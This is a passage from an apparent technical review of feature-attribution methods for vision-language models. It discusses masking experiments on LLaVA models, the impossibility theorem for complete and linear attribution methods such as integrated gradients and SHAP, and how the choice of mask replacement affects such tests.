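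- whether a description of the image still mentioned the object
- whether the answer to "Is there a [object] in this image?" changed from "Yes" to "No"
- whether the model still answered questions such as "What is on the bed?"

In the second test, they applied integrated gradients with 50 steps to the logit of "Yes" and masked the highest-scoring tokens. In describing the method, they don't specify whether a token's score was a signed sum or a norm over its embedding dimensions. A norm could have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because tokens that lowered the logit of "Yes" could also rank near the top.

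The table shows how many of the initially correct answers became wrong. The object tokens include one ring of neighbouring tokens.

| Model and test | About 33 object tokens | 40 tokens by integrated gradients | 40 random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, description | 72% | 49% | 2% |
| LLaVA 1.5, yes or no | 51% | 36% | 0% |
| LLaVA 1.5, other questions | 87% | 50% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Phi, description | 83% | 61% | 9% |
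| LLaVA-Phi, yes or no | 86% | 27% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Phi, other questions | 96% | 57% | 0% |

Masking the object tokens did more damage in every test, although there were fewer of them. On LLaVA 1.5, masking tokens chosen by integrated gradients had a similar effect only when about 100 of the 576 image tokens were masked. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) goes further, citing the comparison as evidence that gradient-based explanations are ineffective in multimodal models.

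The original results don't support such a strong conclusion. Integrated gradients did far better than random tokens, without using the object's location. The object tokens it was compared with came from human annotations, and the study used only photographs in which hiding the object changed the model's answer, so those tokens were already known to matter.

It also compared a group of neighbouring tokens with tokens scored one by one. Masking a whole block removes every copy of redundant information, which masking scattered tokens may not do. The ring of neighbours mattered a great deal, either for this reason or because the image encoder had already spread information to them. Masking only the object's own tokens (13 on average) changed only 33% of LLaVA 1.5's descriptions and 15% of its yes-or-no answers. Masking 20 tokens selected by integrated gradients changed 33% and 21%.

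The LLaVA 1.5 figures for descriptions and yes-or-no questions may also come from a small sample. Neo and colleagues report a dataset of 4,318 images, but all the percentages for object tokens and integrated gradients in these two tests are multiples of 1/39. That suggests a sample of 39 images, so the 72% and 49% in the first row would be 28 and 19 images. The yes-or-no figures for LLaVA-Phi fit a sample of 488 images, so the large gap there is more reliable.

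*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) later repeated this kind of masking on three other models, including some from the InternVL family. It found that the models needed the object tokens to name an object and needed them more to locate it. This supports the claim that the object tokens contain important information, but it doesn't show how well gradients can find them.

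Neo and colleagues also blocked attention from the object tokens and their neighbours to the last token before the answer. When they blocked this direct route in every layer, LLaVA 1.5 still gave 67% of its correct answers to the third set of questions, compared with 13% when they masked the same tokens. Much of the object's influence must therefore reach the answer through other tokens, which fits VTRACE's finding that indirect routes matter.

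### A theorem on complete and linear methods

Even a correctly computed attribution may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves near an input.

For example, suppose the only feature is the brightness v of a patch, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness alone then fixes the patch's score at F(1) − F(0).

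| Model | Score | Effect of slightly raising v from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F = v | 1 | Output rises |
| F = 3v up to v = ½, then 2 − v | 1 | Output falls |
| F = 2v up to v = ½, then 1 | 1 | No change |
| F = \|2v − 1\| − 1 | 0 | Output rises |

The first three models have the same score but each behave differently near the input. The fourth has a score of zero, although its output is more sensitive to v there than the first model's. So raising a feature with a positive score won't necessarily raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it.

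The theorem extends this to inputs with many features. Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. For each kind, take the model on which the user is least likely to answer correctly. The user's probabilities of answering correctly on these two models add up to at most 1. A user who ignores the scores can already reach 1, either by tossing a coin (½ + ½) or by always answering "rising" (1 + 0).

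The result has several conditions. The method must be complete. It must also be linear, in the sense that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Features must vary continuously around the input, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for discrete features with enough possible values. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of values that the question is about. Finally, the possible models must include ones that have either kind of behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

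The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good results on trained models. Two further findings suggest that the problem isn't limited to contrived examples. For the simple family F(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score at x = 1 differs in sign from the local slope in 25% to 50% of cases. In experiments with trained networks on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the effect of changing one feature about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient could do better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature, so their results may not hold for patches. None of the networks was a vision-language model.

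The gradient still correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, and most attribution methods are reliable for linear models. A user who knows more about the model than the theorem assumes may also do better than chance. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

Masking is one way to do this, and the theorem doesn't apply to every masking question. In the second model in the table, setting the patch to black lowers the output from 1 to 0, which matches the score of 1. But the score fails when the patch is set to mid-grey (v = ½), which raises the output from 1 to 1.5.

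### The choice of mask

Masking tests therefore depend on a choice of baseline, as integrated gradients does, and they have the problem of unnatural inputs that Sundararajan and colleagues warn about. The studies in this section replaced image content in different ways, each with its own weakness.

| Use | Replacement | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| VTRACE, rescaling | Padding vectors in place of image tokens | Unlike any normal image token |
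| VTRACE, tests | Blurred image regions | Colours and brightness remain |
| Ky and colleagues | Heavily blurred image patches | Colours and brightness remain |
| Neo and colleagues | The average image token | Neighbouring tokens still contain parts of the object |

Ky and colleagues chose blurring because they feared that black patches would cause erratic behaviour. But blurring a red car leaves it red, so a model could still answer a question about the car's colour correctly after the test had masked it. Neo and colleagues chose an average image token partly because image tokens usually have much larger norms than text tokens, and they wanted the replacement to resemble the language model's normal input.

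The same concern applies to VTRACE's rescaling step, which puts a padding vector meant for text where the model expects an image. In the example with drops of 2, 4 and 4, suppose this mismatch lowered the log-probability by a further 2 whenever the image was masked. The drops would become 4, 4 and 6, and the image's value would rise from 1 to 3 and its share from 25% to 50%. Repeating the calculation with a blurred image or average image tokens would show how much the share depends on the replacement.

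Researchers can't use Madsen and colleagues' approach of training on partly masked inputs to explain an existing vision-language model, because retraining would change the model they want to explain. The Perceptual Score swaps in content from another sample, which keeps each modality natural but can create unlikely combinations of image and question.

The mask can also favour one attribution method over another. If a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's integrated gradients score equals the drop in output when a test replaces that feature with its baseline value. If the test uses a different replacement, correct scores can rank the features in the wrong order for that test. Ky and colleagues computed integrated gradients from a black image but tested it with blurred patches, so the method's middling result may partly reflect this mismatch. Rerunning it with the blurred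 image as the baseline, and with more than 5 steps, would be a fairer test.
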